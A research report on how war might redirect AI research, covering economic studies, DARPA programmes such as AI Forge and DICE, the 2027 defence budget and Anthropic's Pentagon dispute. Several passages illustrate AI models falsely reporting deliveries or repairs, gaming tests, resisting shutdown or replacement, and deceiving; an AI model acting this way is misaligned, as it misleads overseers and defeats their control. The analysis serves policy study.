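Military research could grow at the expense of other work, which economists call crowding out. If a country has a fixed number of suitable engineers, each one who joins a missile project leaves a job unfilled elsewhere, and extra money mostly raises wages. The opposite, crowding in, can happen when public money pays for laboratories and training that companies then use for their own projects.

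Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, looked for both effects in two datasets. One covers 26 industries in 26 countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, from 1987 to 2009, and the other covers French firms from 1980 to 2015. A simple correlation could mislead, because governments may support industries that are already thriving or ones that are struggling. The economists therefore predicted each industry's public funding from its country's total spending on defence research and the share that such an industry usually receives. National totals change with events like the end of the Cold War or the attacks of 11 September 2001, which have little to do with how promising a field such as chemistry looks that year. The economists used only the changes in public funding that this prediction could explain.

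Moretti and colleagues found that government-funded research led companies to spend more of their own money on research, an effect called crowding in. When government-funded research in an industry rose by 10 per cent, companies' own research spending rose by about 5 per cent the next year, with a wide margin of error of about 1 to 9 per cent. For individual French firms the increase was only 1.2 per cent, and the estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero. They calculate that $3 billion of defence research in the American aerospace industry in 2002 brought in about $1.9 billion of private research.

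One objection is that companies may have been responding to expected orders. After the 2001 attacks, an aircraft maker might have spent more on research because it hoped to sell more warplanes. To test this, the economists looked at military wages and purchases other than research, and found that neither predicted private research. They concede that this makes the objection less likely but does not rule it out.

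A bigger problem for the Taiwan question is that these data come from ordinary changes in defence budgets. American defence research rose by a third between 2001 and 2004, a small change next to OSRD's growth. Crowding in also requires extra researchers. In the OECD data, public funding was associated with more research jobs and a smaller rise in pay, which suggests that companies could find people. But this is only a correlation, and the more careful estimates are too imprecise to confirm it. OSRD ran short of physicists long before it ran short of money, and a sudden military demand for AI specialists could cause a similar shortage.

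Even if crowding in did occur, it would support the claim that war pulls AI toward military uses, because companies would be adding their own money to the government's. The data do not show what the companies studied. An aircraft maker's own spending on early work for its next bomber counts as private research, and so does its spending on a quieter airliner.

Public funding in one country also raised private research in the same industry in other countries, especially those with similar technology. American spending on military AI might therefore speed up capabilities research in countries that were not fighting.

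### The cost of changing fields

Researchers who move to war work have to learn a new subject, and their first efforts may be weak. A 2025 study in *Nature* measured how far each new piece of work departed from its author's earlier research. The further scientists moved, the less impact the new work had, which the study calls the "pivot penalty".

The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a review of an earlier version of the paper, praises the data and the wide reach of the method. The reviewer thought the study paid too little attention to the benefits of changing fields, and questioned its use of journals instead of fields. The reviewer also suggested that part of the penalty might reflect the timing of rewards or changes in what journals prefer to publish.

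Wartime experience fits the pivot penalty poorly. Many of the physicists who built microwave radar had never worked on radar before. According to Gross and Sampat, papers from OSRD's medical contracts were nearly four times as likely to be among the most cited 1 per cent as other papers on the same subject from the same year. But that figure does not compare people who changed fields with people who stayed, and OSRD had first pick of the country's scientists. The penalty could well be real on average but avoidable for a rich programme that recruits the best people and gives them a clear problem.

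For alignment researchers, much would depend on how far the war work was from their earlier research. Someone who studies how language models deceive their users might move fairly easily to testing whether a military planning model reports its own errors. Moving to drone guidance software would probably waste more of their knowledge. Those who returned after the war would also have to catch up on changes in the field.

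### Secrecy orders

Secrecy can make researchers leave a subject even while funding attracts others to it. During the Second World War, the American patent office issued secrecy orders, which barred disclosure, on more than 11,000 patent applications. It cancelled the orders en masse when the war ended.

Gross (2019), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, studied how these orders affected the firms that received them and later invention. The firms shifted their patenting away from the affected classes of technology, and the shift lasted until at least 1960, about fifteen years after the orders ended. The firms may have put their people and equipment into other work and seen no reason to move them back, or they may have feared that the government would issue such orders again.

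The orders also restricted commercial use and held back follow-on inventions, which build on earlier ones. An engineer who never hears about a better vacuum tube cannot improve it, and might spend a year inventing it again. But Gross concludes that the orders appear to have kept sensitive technology out of public view. A government at war might knowingly accept the loss of follow-on inventions in return for that secrecy.

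Patents are an awkward measure of this harm. A firm that no longer trusts the patent office may patent less but keep doing the same research and protect the results as trade secrets. The patent office also chose which inventions to put under secrecy orders by their military importance, and military demand collapsed in 1945, so any estimate has to separate the effect of the orders from the effect of that fall in demand.

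The lasting retreat from secret technologies and the lasting growth of the technologies that OSRD funded can both be true, even though the two groups probably overlapped, since radar inventions were the sort that officials wanted to hide. Public money could have expanded electronics as a whole while secrecy pushed some firms out of parts of it. The field might have grown even more without the secrecy orders.

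Alignment researchers mostly publish papers and seldom patent anything, so secrecy orders would rarely affect them directly. Classified results and closed models would affect them more. A doctoral student who needs publications might avoid a topic if the government had classified a colleague's work on it, and might still avoid it after the restriction ended. This is a guess, because the evidence is about firms rather than individual researchers, but the incentive is similar.

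### Scientists cut off from foreign research

The First World War split science into two camps. Journals from enemy countries arrived very late, and organisers cancelled international conferences or invited only one side. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted their colleagues from Germany and its former allies to punish them for their war work.

In *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (2018), Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger measured what this did to research. They built lists of the world's university scientists in 1900 and 1914 from more than 60,000 entries in a directory of professors. They then matched the lists to papers in 160 leading journals from 1900 to 1930, Nobel Prize nominations, and the text of 2.5 million American patents.

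They first checked whether scientists had lost touch with work from the other side. Before the war, a chemist in Chicago might have cited a Berlin paper from the previous year. The study's estimates imply that after 1914, the share of references to recent research from the enemy camp fell by roughly half. Measured relative to references to research from home, the fall was about 85 per cent, but this greatly exaggerates the break because it also counts the rise in those references. For the most important 1 per cent of research, the relative measure gives a fall of 131 per cent, whereas a simple decline cannot exceed 100 per cent. The break was severe, and citations had not fully recovered by 1930.

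Scientists seem to have cited fewer new enemy papers because they did not know about them. If they had been refusing to cite the enemy out of patriotism, they should also have stopped citing enemy papers from before the war, but citations to those papers did not fall unusually.

To measure the damage, Iaria and colleagues compared scientists who had relied on the best research from enemy countries with those who had relied on the best research from home. American biochemists were in the first group and American biologists in the second. Both worked through the same war, but the biochemists lost access to much more of the research they used to read. After 1914 they published about 30 per cent fewer papers a year than expected from the biologists' record.

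The quality of the work fell too. Scientists who had depended on the other camp produced less research that led to a Nobel nomination. They also introduced fewer new words in their paper titles, which the economists used as a sign of new ideas, and fewer new words that later appeared in patents. One word from this period, "magnetron", appears 9,638 times in later patents.

Losing access to the very best work did the most harm. Scientists who had relied on the top 1 per cent of foreign research lost at least twice as much output as those who had relied on the top 3 or 5 per cent. The more productive half of scientists lost 5 to 15 times as many papers as the less productive half, though they had published more to begin with.

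The economists tested whether the war had hurt these scientists in some other way. The results held when they left out chemists, many of whom worked on poison gas, when they counted only journals from a scientist's own camp, and when they allowed for separate changes in each field within each camp. They also went through more than 6,500 obituaries and found that scientists who relied on foreign work had not died at an unusual rate. But they could not separate the effect of lost reading from that of lost visits, letters and friendships, because all of these stopped together. And they defined the best research by its citations over the following century, which no scientist in 1914 could have known.

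A war over Taiwan would probably end many contacts between American and Chinese researchers. But a paper on the internet is much harder to stop than a crate of journals, so a break as sharp as the one in 1914 seems unlikely as long as both sides keep publishing. I think it is more worrying that they might stop publishing.

If the leading laboratories kept their best results secret, researchers in their own countries would lose access to them as well. This could badly hurt alignment research outside those laboratories, but capabilities researchers would lose many of the same papers, so it is not clear which field would fall behind.

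### What patents and papers leave out

These economists all measured research that left a public record or appeared in a budget. None of them measured safety research that people neglected because of a war, though this would be possible in principle. DDT, for example, was the most common subject in the chemistry division of OSRD's medical branch. A count of all DDT papers combines those on how well it killed insects with those on how it harmed people and wildlife, but someone could count the two groups separately and see whether the second lagged behind.

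Comparing gaps between subjects also hides losses. Suppose two subjects each produce 100 papers a year. A war programme funds one, whose output rises to 120, while the other loses researchers and falls to 80. The funded subject now produces 50 per cent more than the unfunded one, and an economist could report a large gain although the total has not changed. Such losses are unlikely to explain the long-run results for medicine, because biomedical research as a whole grew rapidly after 1945. They could easily matter during the war itself, when the supply of scientists was nearly fixed.

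The evidence that war would turn AI toward military capability is fairly good. Wartime funding changed what Americans invented for at least 25 years, and defence money seems to attract private money to the same industries. The evidence that alignment research would shrink is indirect at best. The secrecy orders and the collapse of scientific exchange show two ways in which a war can unintentionally damage research, but neither involved weapons work displacing safety work.

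### Whether alignment research could benefit from persistence

The same evidence gives some reason to hope that if a wartime programme did pay for alignment research, the gains would last. The medical subjects that kept growing were the ones with little research before the war, and alignment is a young field, small compared with AI as a whole. A programme might also leave universities and companies with trained people and tools they could keep using, as happened with penicillin.

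Even money meant for other work might advance alignment research. Robert Sproull, a former director of ARPA, said that people working on an applied problem often discover "that buried in it is a really very fundamental problem". Gross and Sampat quote him to help explain why applied medical research led to so much basic science. A military team might begin by asking why a logistics model keeps reporting deliveries that never happened. If the team found that the model had learned to give answers that its graders rated highly, it would be facing an alignment problem, and other researchers could use the answer if the military let them read it.

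Several things could prevent this. If the money went mainly to assurance research, as OSRD's record suggests it might, assurance is what would persist. Even a well-funded subject can fade when the need for it passes, as antimalarial research did. The electronics clusters kept growing because companies could sell what they made there. Some alignment research has buyers too, but research on the dangers of future models is much harder to sell.

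If wartime increases in research lasted, capabilities research would benefit too, and it would probably have received far more money. If a war programme doubled alignment research and tripled capabilities research, and both increases lasted, alignment would have more researchers than before but be further behind capabilities.

The delay before the benefits appeared may be the most serious difficulty. OSRD's clusters fell back after the war and did not pull ahead until the 1950s, and the new medical knowledge took several years to reach the textbooks. AI models now change substantially within months. If a war came while companies or governments were close to building systems that nobody knew how to control, benefits that took ten years to appear would come too late.

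## What US military funders now ask of AI researchers

Whether a wartime programme would pay for any alignment research depends on what military funders want, and their calls for proposals are the most direct public evidence of that. An agency at war would probably begin by funding more of the research it already wanted. The National Defense Research Committee started in much this way in 1940, working from lists of projects that the Army and Navy already had.

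### Basic research with a military purpose

Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024), in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, studied grant solicitations that the Defense Department issued between late 2007 and late 2023. They started with 46,175 solicitations from the federal government's public grants database, of which 9,292 came from the Defense Department. Keeping only PDF files left 7,187 documents.

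The three researchers could not read all of these closely, so they used software to choose which ones to read. A searchable database let them look up keywords by agency and date. A clustering program grouped titles that differed by only a few characters, often just the year, and so identified programmes that the department reissues regularly. A topic model, which sorts text by the words that tend to occur together, divided passages into 40 themes. They then read three long-running series of basic research calls and a selection from 101 search results for DARPA calls on AI.

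Widder and colleagues found that officials who fund basic research still reward military relevance. The 2024 call for the Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship, named after OSRD's director, invited "blue sky" research and quoted the Defense Department's definition of basic research as work without specific applications in mind. But the research also had to relate to "long-term national security needs", and the fellowship's aims included training students for the defence workforce. An Army call for basic research on laser sensing suggested that the results could help artillery find targets. Widder and colleagues argue that applicants learn to frame their problems as the military would, while the word "basic" lets them think of their work as unconnected with war.

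DARPA's *Information Processing Techniques Office Office-Wide* (2026) is an open call for radical ideas in basic and applied computing research. Reviewers first screen out any proposal that lacks "depth of mission understanding, and operational realism". They then judge the rest on scientific merit first and relevance to DARPA's mission second.

Influence also runs from the universities to the military. In some funding calls from 2017 and 2018, officials complained of the "crippling fragility" of deep learning, the method behind today's AI models, and in several they barred applicants from using it. From about 2020 officials wrote as if its military use were inevitable, though they still listed its weaknesses. Widder and colleagues call this the "one small problem" move, in which officials praise a method, name a flaw that prevents its use in battle, and offer money to fix the flaw. This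 fits Kevles's picture of scientists who helped build the system that supported them. It also suggests how alignment research could enter a military budget, with misalignment treated as one more flaw to fix in a system the funder already means to use.

The study relies on funding calls, which describe what officials hope to buy. The researchers who win the money may do something else, as McCarthy's laboratory did with robots. Widder and colleagues acknowledge that contract records would deepen their work. They present their reading as a way to raise questions, not as a survey, so they cannot say what share of calls rewards military relevance. They are open critics of American militarism, and other readers might have chosen less striking examples. Their collection ends in 2023, before the department's spending plans for AI grew to their present size.

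### The 2027 budget request

The Defense Department, also called the Department of War since September 2025, sent Congress its 2027 budget request in April 2026. The dollar figures below are in billions and come from the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026). The shares are calculated from those figures.

| | 2025 actual | 2026 total | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research | 2.7 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
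| Applied research | 6.2 | 7.9 | 6.1 |
| All research, development and testing | 143.3 | 210.4 | 343.7 |
| Basic and applied share | 6.2% | 4.9% | 2.4% |

The department wants to spend 63 per cent more on research and development overall, but 11 per cent less on basic research and 23 per cent less on applied research. It may not get all of this. More than a third of the total is "mandatory" money, which the department wants Congress to provide through a separate process called reconciliation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026). If mandatory money is left out of both years, the total still rises by about half, while basic research falls by 9 per cent and applied research by 15 per cent.

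Much of the growth is not research in the ordinary sense. A Pentagon official told DefenseScoop (2026) that all of the roughly $70 billion for drones and defences against them would go into existing systems and technologies. Officials can use development money to buy equipment, usually in small lots. The falling share in the table therefore exaggerates the department's turn away from research, although research funding also falls in dollar terms.

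Most of the new AI money would go to equipment. The Department of War's *Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) includes $46 billion for AI infrastructure, such as government-owned computing centres where the military could train and run models. Another $53.6 billion would pay for drones and related systems, including $4.5 billion for software that lets autonomous machines work together. The department also wants $2.4 billion for "AI-enabled deterrence", whose details it keeps secret. It wants a further $500 million for projects that would demonstrate the "accelerated pace" of its new AI strategy by applying AI to cyber operations, intelligence reports, manufacturing and maintenance.

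For comparison, Widder and colleagues report that $1.8 billion was requested for AI research, development and testing in 2024. The categories differ too much to calculate a growth rate, but the requests have clearly grown.

The department's published descriptions of these items do not mention alignment. Alignment researchers could make good use of $46 billion of computing equipment if the military gave them time on it.

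The Army's part of the request shows the same preference on a smaller scale. Three budget lines for AI and machine learning research, which totaled $68 million in 2026, have no figure for 2027, though the Army may have moved the work elsewhere. It wants to raise one line for technology against small drones from $7.8 million to $156.5 million.

Basic AI research gained from the military build-up of the 1980s, but the 2027 request suggests that a growing defence budget does not always protect basic research.

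The request would also cut the department's separate account for operational testing, which pays for independent oversight of how weapons perform in realistic conditions, from $336 million to $112 million. The armed services do much of their testing with other money, so testing as a whole would not necessarily fall by two-thirds. Still, the cut is odd when the department is buying so many new autonomous machines, and it is a reason to doubt that armies will naturally pay to check their weapons.

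### Programmes for AI that soldiers can trust

The main counterargument is that armed forces need systems they can trust, so they will fund alignment out of self-interest. In March 2024 Matt Turek, deputy director of DARPA's information technology office, said that trustworthy AI was an important goal for the agency, especially where AI makes life-or-death recommendations (ASDNews, *DARPA Aims to Develop AI, Autonomy Applications Warfighters Can Trust*, 2024). DARPA has the money to pursue this goal, having spent more than $2 billion on AI since 2018 under one campaign alone (DARPA, *Reimagining the future of artificial intelligence for national security*).

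Several of DARPA's programmes, however, seem to fund assurance rather than alignment. In 2021 the agency sought ways for vehicles, ships and drone swarms to respond to events their designers had not predicted. For example, if a wave damages a ship's rudder, its software might learn to steer with the engines. This research is valuable, but the ship's goal is already settled.

In March 2025 DARPA issued a call named *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*. Research on securing battlefield AI mainly protects systems from enemy attacks rather than addressing problems with the systems' own aims. The tools could still be useful for alignment, since a team good at provoking failures may also find some that no enemy planted.

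Another DARPA programme, CLARA, combines machine learning with automated reasoning, in which software draws conclusions using explicit logical rules. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program* lists logical explainability among the requirements. Explainability of this kind would let an engineer check why a system recommended one convoy route over another. The programme might produce safer alternatives to today's large models for some jobs, but it would reveal little about those models, whose behaviour does not come from rules that anyone can read.

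DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (AIQ) is more general and aims to develop mathematical guarantees about what generative AI can do. One group of teams works on the theory and another on ways to evaluate models, according to the New Jersey Institute of Technology's summary of the call, *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)*. In May 2025 DARPA gave a contract to SRI, one of ARPA's old AI centres, according to SAM Daily's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (2025). A guarantee about a model's abilities would not show what the model would try to do, but if mathematicians could prove that a model was unable to plan a cyberattack, its goals would matter less.

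DARPA comes closer to alignment research in Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence (DICE), a programme on groups of AI agents that coordinate without a central controller. In its notice for the programme, DARPA wants these groups to withstand "rogue" agents that might develop "misaligned instrumental goals". An instrumental goal is one adopted as a means to another goal. For instance, an agent ordered to keep a supply route open might try to stop anyone from switching it off, because it could not guard the route if switched off. Alignment researchers have worried about this kind of behaviour for years. According to Govly, the programme lasts 36 months, in phases of nine, 15 and 12 months.

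DARPA wants the agents to stay aligned with "commander's intent" throughout a long mission. This counts as alignment research, since the commander is the user. The programme is also capabilities research, because it would let larger groups of agents operate for longer with less supervision. If both parts succeeded, the military would have better-controlled agents and a reason to trust them with more, so the overall risk could rise or fall.

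DARPA has also invited proposals for simulated auctions and markets in which researchers can measure how AI agents behave. The agents would be free to cooperate or deceive, and researchers would not have to decide beforehand which traits were harmful. These simulations could expose deception in a general-purpose model, but only the kinds that benefit an agent in a market.

In May 2026 DARPA gave the office responsible for much of this work its old name, IPTO (DARPA 2026). The office's description of its AI work ends with the aim of reducing the "misalignment of machine actions and human interests". This is one sentence in a long list of aims, but Licklider's office had nothing like it in the 1960s. A wartime official who wanted to fund alignment could at least cite this aim as one the office already had.

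### AI Forge

The best evidence that military demand can extend to alignment research is AI Forge, a programme that DARPA launched publicly in June 2026 with the National Science Foundation and the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The White House had called for such a programme in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. In January 2026, officials met with eight frontier AI companies and chief AI officers from more than 15 military and intelligence agencies to agree on what to study.

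DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) lists 15 research challenges for universities. Five concern interpretability (working out why a model behaves as it does), five concern control (keeping a model's behaviour within the limits that people set), and five concern resistance to deliberate attack. DARPA says companies neglect these problems because solving them brings no immediate commercial payoff.

Alignment researchers would recognise many of the challenges. DARPA mentions goal misspecification, in which developers train a model towards an objective that doesn't capture what they want. A model rewarded for the number of repairs it reports might learn to report repairs that nobody made. DARPA also warns of "internal misalignment", where an agent's learned goals diverge from its operator's intent, and of agents that notice they are being tested and game the test. It wants researchers to develop tests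 for deception and lay the groundwork for human control over more capable future systems. Useful solutions to these problems would apply to civilian models too.

In one place, though, DARPA uses an alignment term in a narrower sense than alignment researchers do. It describes goal misgeneralisation as a learned capability that fails when the model meets a new situation. Alignment researchers usually mean the more worrying case in which the capability survives but the goal turns out to be wrong. Suppose a model learns to guard a warehouse, and every intruder in its training data wears a red jacket. If it fails to recognise intruders at night, its capability has failed, and more reliable night vision would solve the problem. If it skilfully chases anyone in a red jacket, including the owner, it has learned the wrong goal, which better night vision would not correct.

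DARPA revises the list about every six months. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* gives the second version, which has nine challenges and a new heading for assurance. The two challenges under that heading closely resemble two that DARPA had previously listed under interpretability and control, so the change is less of a turn away from alignment than it may appear. The second version also has a separate challenge on controlling AI that does research and development by itself, which is closer to alignment researchers' long-term worries than most of what DARPA has funded before.

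AI Forge offers modest sums. In an open letter to universities, its manager, Matthew Marge, suggested projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more, lasting up to a year. GovSignals' *About AI Forge* gives a cap of $1.5 million for each project in the first round, with computing provided separately. In late August 2026 the page listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects. Even if every institution won the maximum, the awards would total $194 million, about 0.4 per cent of what the department wants for AI infrastructure.

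The rules also allow only universities and military academies to lead a project. Each can submit only one proposal per round, and the lead researchers must be American citizens or permanent residents. Much alignment research takes place in companies and charities, which could join only as partners.

### Help for alignment, or a substitute

*Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, the forum post that published Marge's letter, argues that bringing officials, companies and academics together is crucial for getting alignment research into government and military systems. This is a good argument, because an army can't use a method for catching deceptive models if it doesn't know the method exists, and armies are among the users whose mistakes could do the most harm.

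Military money could also enlarge the field of alignment research. Most of the 129 institutions are not known for such work, so some projects may bring in people who would otherwise have studied something else. AI Forge expects researchers to release their results under open licences, so a civilian laboratory could use a better test for deception as soon as it was released. The growth might last, as it did in the newer subjects that OSRD's medical branch funded.

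The argument that military demand narrows research starts with what the funder takes for granted. DARPA wants researchers to contain AI agents "without degrading mission effectiveness". In another challenge, it says the benefits of systems that keep learning in the field outweigh the risks, and asks for ways to make them secure. It does not ask whether the military should use such systems yet. A researcher who concluded that it should not would be in a similar position to Franck's committee, which advised against dropping a bomb that its colleagues were still building. The comparison is a little unfair to AI Forge, which also wants evidence that officials could use to refuse to certify a system, though that is much easier than deciding not to build the system's successors.

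The timetable also favours narrow problems. A professor who must give a demonstration after twelve months has good reason to choose a fault that existing models already show. Research on how to supervise models much more capable than today's may take years to produce anything an officer can see working. The speech researchers ARPA funded had five years and still could not satisfy the agency.

Whether military demand is enough therefore depends largely on whether a misaligned model would fail at the task its users set. The military has good reason to fix a supply model that hides missed deliveries, because its officers will eventually run short of shells. But another model might do all its work well because it has learned that good work keeps it in service, and still resist any attempt to replace it. Performance tests could not distinguish it from a model with the goals its developers intended,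 so researchers would have to study its reasoning or internal workings. AI Forge includes some research of this sort, but DARPA's earlier assurance programmes mostly do not.

On balance, the documents suggest that a wartime Pentagon would be unlikely to abandon alignment research altogether. Officials now know the field's vocabulary, and some of the problems it studies already hinder their work. They seem more likely to protect the part that helps them use AI sooner, and to spend far more on the AI itself. Research on future models could still lose people to these contracts.

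Secrecy could also reduce the benefit to everyone else. The government chose to make AI Forge open and could reverse that choice in later rounds. In its June call for research, DARPA reserved the sole right to decide whether a project counts as fundamental research, which scientists can normally publish. In a war, officials might reasonably fear that a paper on how American models fail would show an enemy how to make them fail. If they kept such research secret, the military could learn to detect a dangerous fault in its own models while the companies training the next civilian models did not know about it.

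## AI companies and researchers in the conflicts of 2022 to 2026

Armed forces have used AI in several wars since 2022, so these wars offer a more direct way to check whether war redirects AI research. But military use of AI is easy to confuse with the redirection of research. An officer who asks a commercial chatbot to summarise intercepted messages is using a product that would exist anyway. Research would be redirected if, for example, the company's engineers stopped improving the chatbot's medical advice and taught it to recognise tanks instead. Most of the public evidence is about use, and very little of it concerns alignment research.

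### Scientists and engineers in Ukraine and Israel

Ukraine has lost many of its scientists. De Rassenfosse, Murovana and Uhlbach surveyed about 2,500 Ukrainian scientists for *The effects of war on Ukrainian research* (2023). About 18.5 per cent had left the country. Of those who stayed, about 15 per cent had left research and roughly a fifth could not physically get to their institutions.

These figures measure how much research lost, but they don't distinguish a computer scientist who joined the infantry from one who now writes software for drones. The war has greatly shortened the time it takes to develop AI-enabled weapons, so some engineers have clearly taken up that work. But they could have come from civilian software companies as easily as from universities.

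Israel is a clearer example of AI specialists changing their work. After the Hamas attack of October 2023, the army called up several hundred thousand reservists. Industry estimates at the time suggested that they included 10 to 15 per cent of the country's technology workers, though many of these served in ordinary combat units. The New York Times article *Israel's A.I. Experiments in Gaza War Raise Ethical Concerns* (Frenkel and Odenheimer, 2025) describes how the army's signals intelligence branch, Unit 8200, paired serving soldiers with reservists who worked at Google, Microsoft and Meta to develop AI tools for the war, including an Arabic language model. Reserve duty moved these people from civilian companies to military AI without a new contract or research budget.

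The army also bought much more of the AI that American companies were already selling. The Associated Press investigation *As Israel uses US-made AI models in war* (Biesecker, Mednick and Burke, 2025) found that the army's use of AI from Microsoft and OpenAI in March 2024 was nearly 200 times the level just before the attack. This increase does not show that either company changed its research.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

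The United States is a better test in one respect, because it has several frontier labs. In 2026 its government tried to force one of them, Anthropic, to drop its limits on military use.

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's main model, since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a person deciding. The fullest record of what followed is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The two limits were only written terms, since Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see what the military asked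 Claude to do.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on a new platform for its staff and told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put a similar term in every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might instead use emergency powers to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

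Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused publicly on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), he argued that surveillance law had not kept up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and a capable model could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. His objection to autonomous weapons was mainly practical. He thought they might one day be critical for defence, but that today's models were not reliable enough to run them.

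Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make such systems more reliable, and that the Pentagon had not accepted. This would have been assurance research, so the episode is weak evidence that a military will not always pay for it. But this is one side's account, and the Pentagon may have preferred to do the work itself or with another company.

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal letter arrived on 4 March. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) read it as much narrower than the announcement, covering only the use of Claude as a direct part of military contracts. On the morning the letter arrived, Emil Michael, the Pentagon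 official who had written the case against Anthropic, emailed Amodei about draft contract terms and said "I think we are very close here".

Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. He was also troubled that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. According to court papers, press reports linked the executive's questions to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Amodei had already told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in that operation.

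#### Two courts, two laws

Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it in public and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Hegseth had misused the first law, which concerns adversaries who might sabotage military systems. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. It had not rebutted Anthropic's evidence that the company could not access, change or shut down a model after delivery. Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

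On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) is the fullest press account. The site is little known, but the article's outline matches ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The majority held that the second law, passed in 2018, covers the risk that anyone, even with good intentions, might manipulate a product so that it fails to work. Anthropic could not alter a model after delivery, but it shaped Claude's behaviour whenever it trained a new version, and the military would need new versions. The majority did not reject Lin's reading of the first law.

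This reasoning could affect alignment research more than the loss of one contract would. Developers commonly train models to decline certain requests so that the models behave as intended. If the ability to shape a model this way can count as a security risk, developers who supply the military have a reason to do less of this training, or at least to talk about it less. The majority did not condemn such training in general, and said the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic because it refused an essential contract term, not because it campaigned for AI regulation.

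Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" in the 2018 law meant deception or sabotage, not openly enforcing agreed limits. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

At the hearing in May, the two judges who later formed the majority worried that Claude was unpredictable, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. One called it "a fundamental black box". Every rival model the Pentagon might buy instead is a black box too. Making models more predictable and working out what happens inside them are central aims of alignment research, so the judges' worry is also a good argument for funding more of it.

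On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse predicted that day that it would probably agree to the rehearing, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026). He noted that the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, both the California ruling and the appeals ruling stand.

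#### What the dispute changed

Anthropic risked losing much more than the value of its Pentagon agreement. It told the California court that the full set of restrictions could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, because contractors and other customers might abandon Claude. More than a hundred business customers had asked how dealing with the company could affect them. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year had switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Lin limited the damage by suspending the government's measures in late March.

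Anthropic's alignment research depends on the same revenue and investors as its products, so a loss that large could have reduced that research, though the court record does not show that it did. The evidence of harm to openness is somewhat better. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies told the court that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about the risks of advanced AI. This was a prediction, but they work in the field and know what their colleagues are afraid to say.

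The government also kept working with Anthropic after calling it a threat. In April, the company briefed several agencies on Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity skills, and gave government partners access. Senior White House officials discussed working with the company on it. A government that needs a lab's best model may find it hard to cut the lab off for long, which gives the lab some bargaining power. That power would presumably be weaker if a competitor had an equally good model and no objections.

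### The terms other labs accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement the day after Trump's order. It accepted "all lawful purposes" but said it had kept three limits, including the two that Anthropic had wanted. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) explains how this was supposed to work. The military would use the models only through the cloud, so it could not install them in a drone. OpenAI would run and update the safeguards. Engineers with security clearances would help the government, with cleared safety and alignment researchers "in the loop". On 2 March the company added wording against deliberate surveillance of Americans, including through data bought from brokers.

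The clause on weapons is weaker than OpenAI's summary of it. It bars the military from letting the models direct autonomous weapons on their own only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. But no American law bans lethal autonomous weapons, as Senator Elizabeth Warren pointed out in a letter to Hegseth (Warren (2026)). Pentagon policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" and leaves officials to decide what is appropriate. OpenAI says that its contract holds the military to the policies in force when it signed, even if officials later loosen them. But the only dated Pentagon policy in the passages OpenAI has published is a directive on testing autonomous systems. Restricting the models to the cloud probably gives more protection than the clause's wording.

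Google reached a deal in late April that let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. The contract has language against mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without human oversight, but eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* reports that Google has no right to veto lawful military decisions. Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), which relied on earlier reporting by The Information.

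| | Anthropic, before the dispute | OpenAI | Google, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | Many military uses, with two bans | All lawful purposes | Any lawful government purpose |
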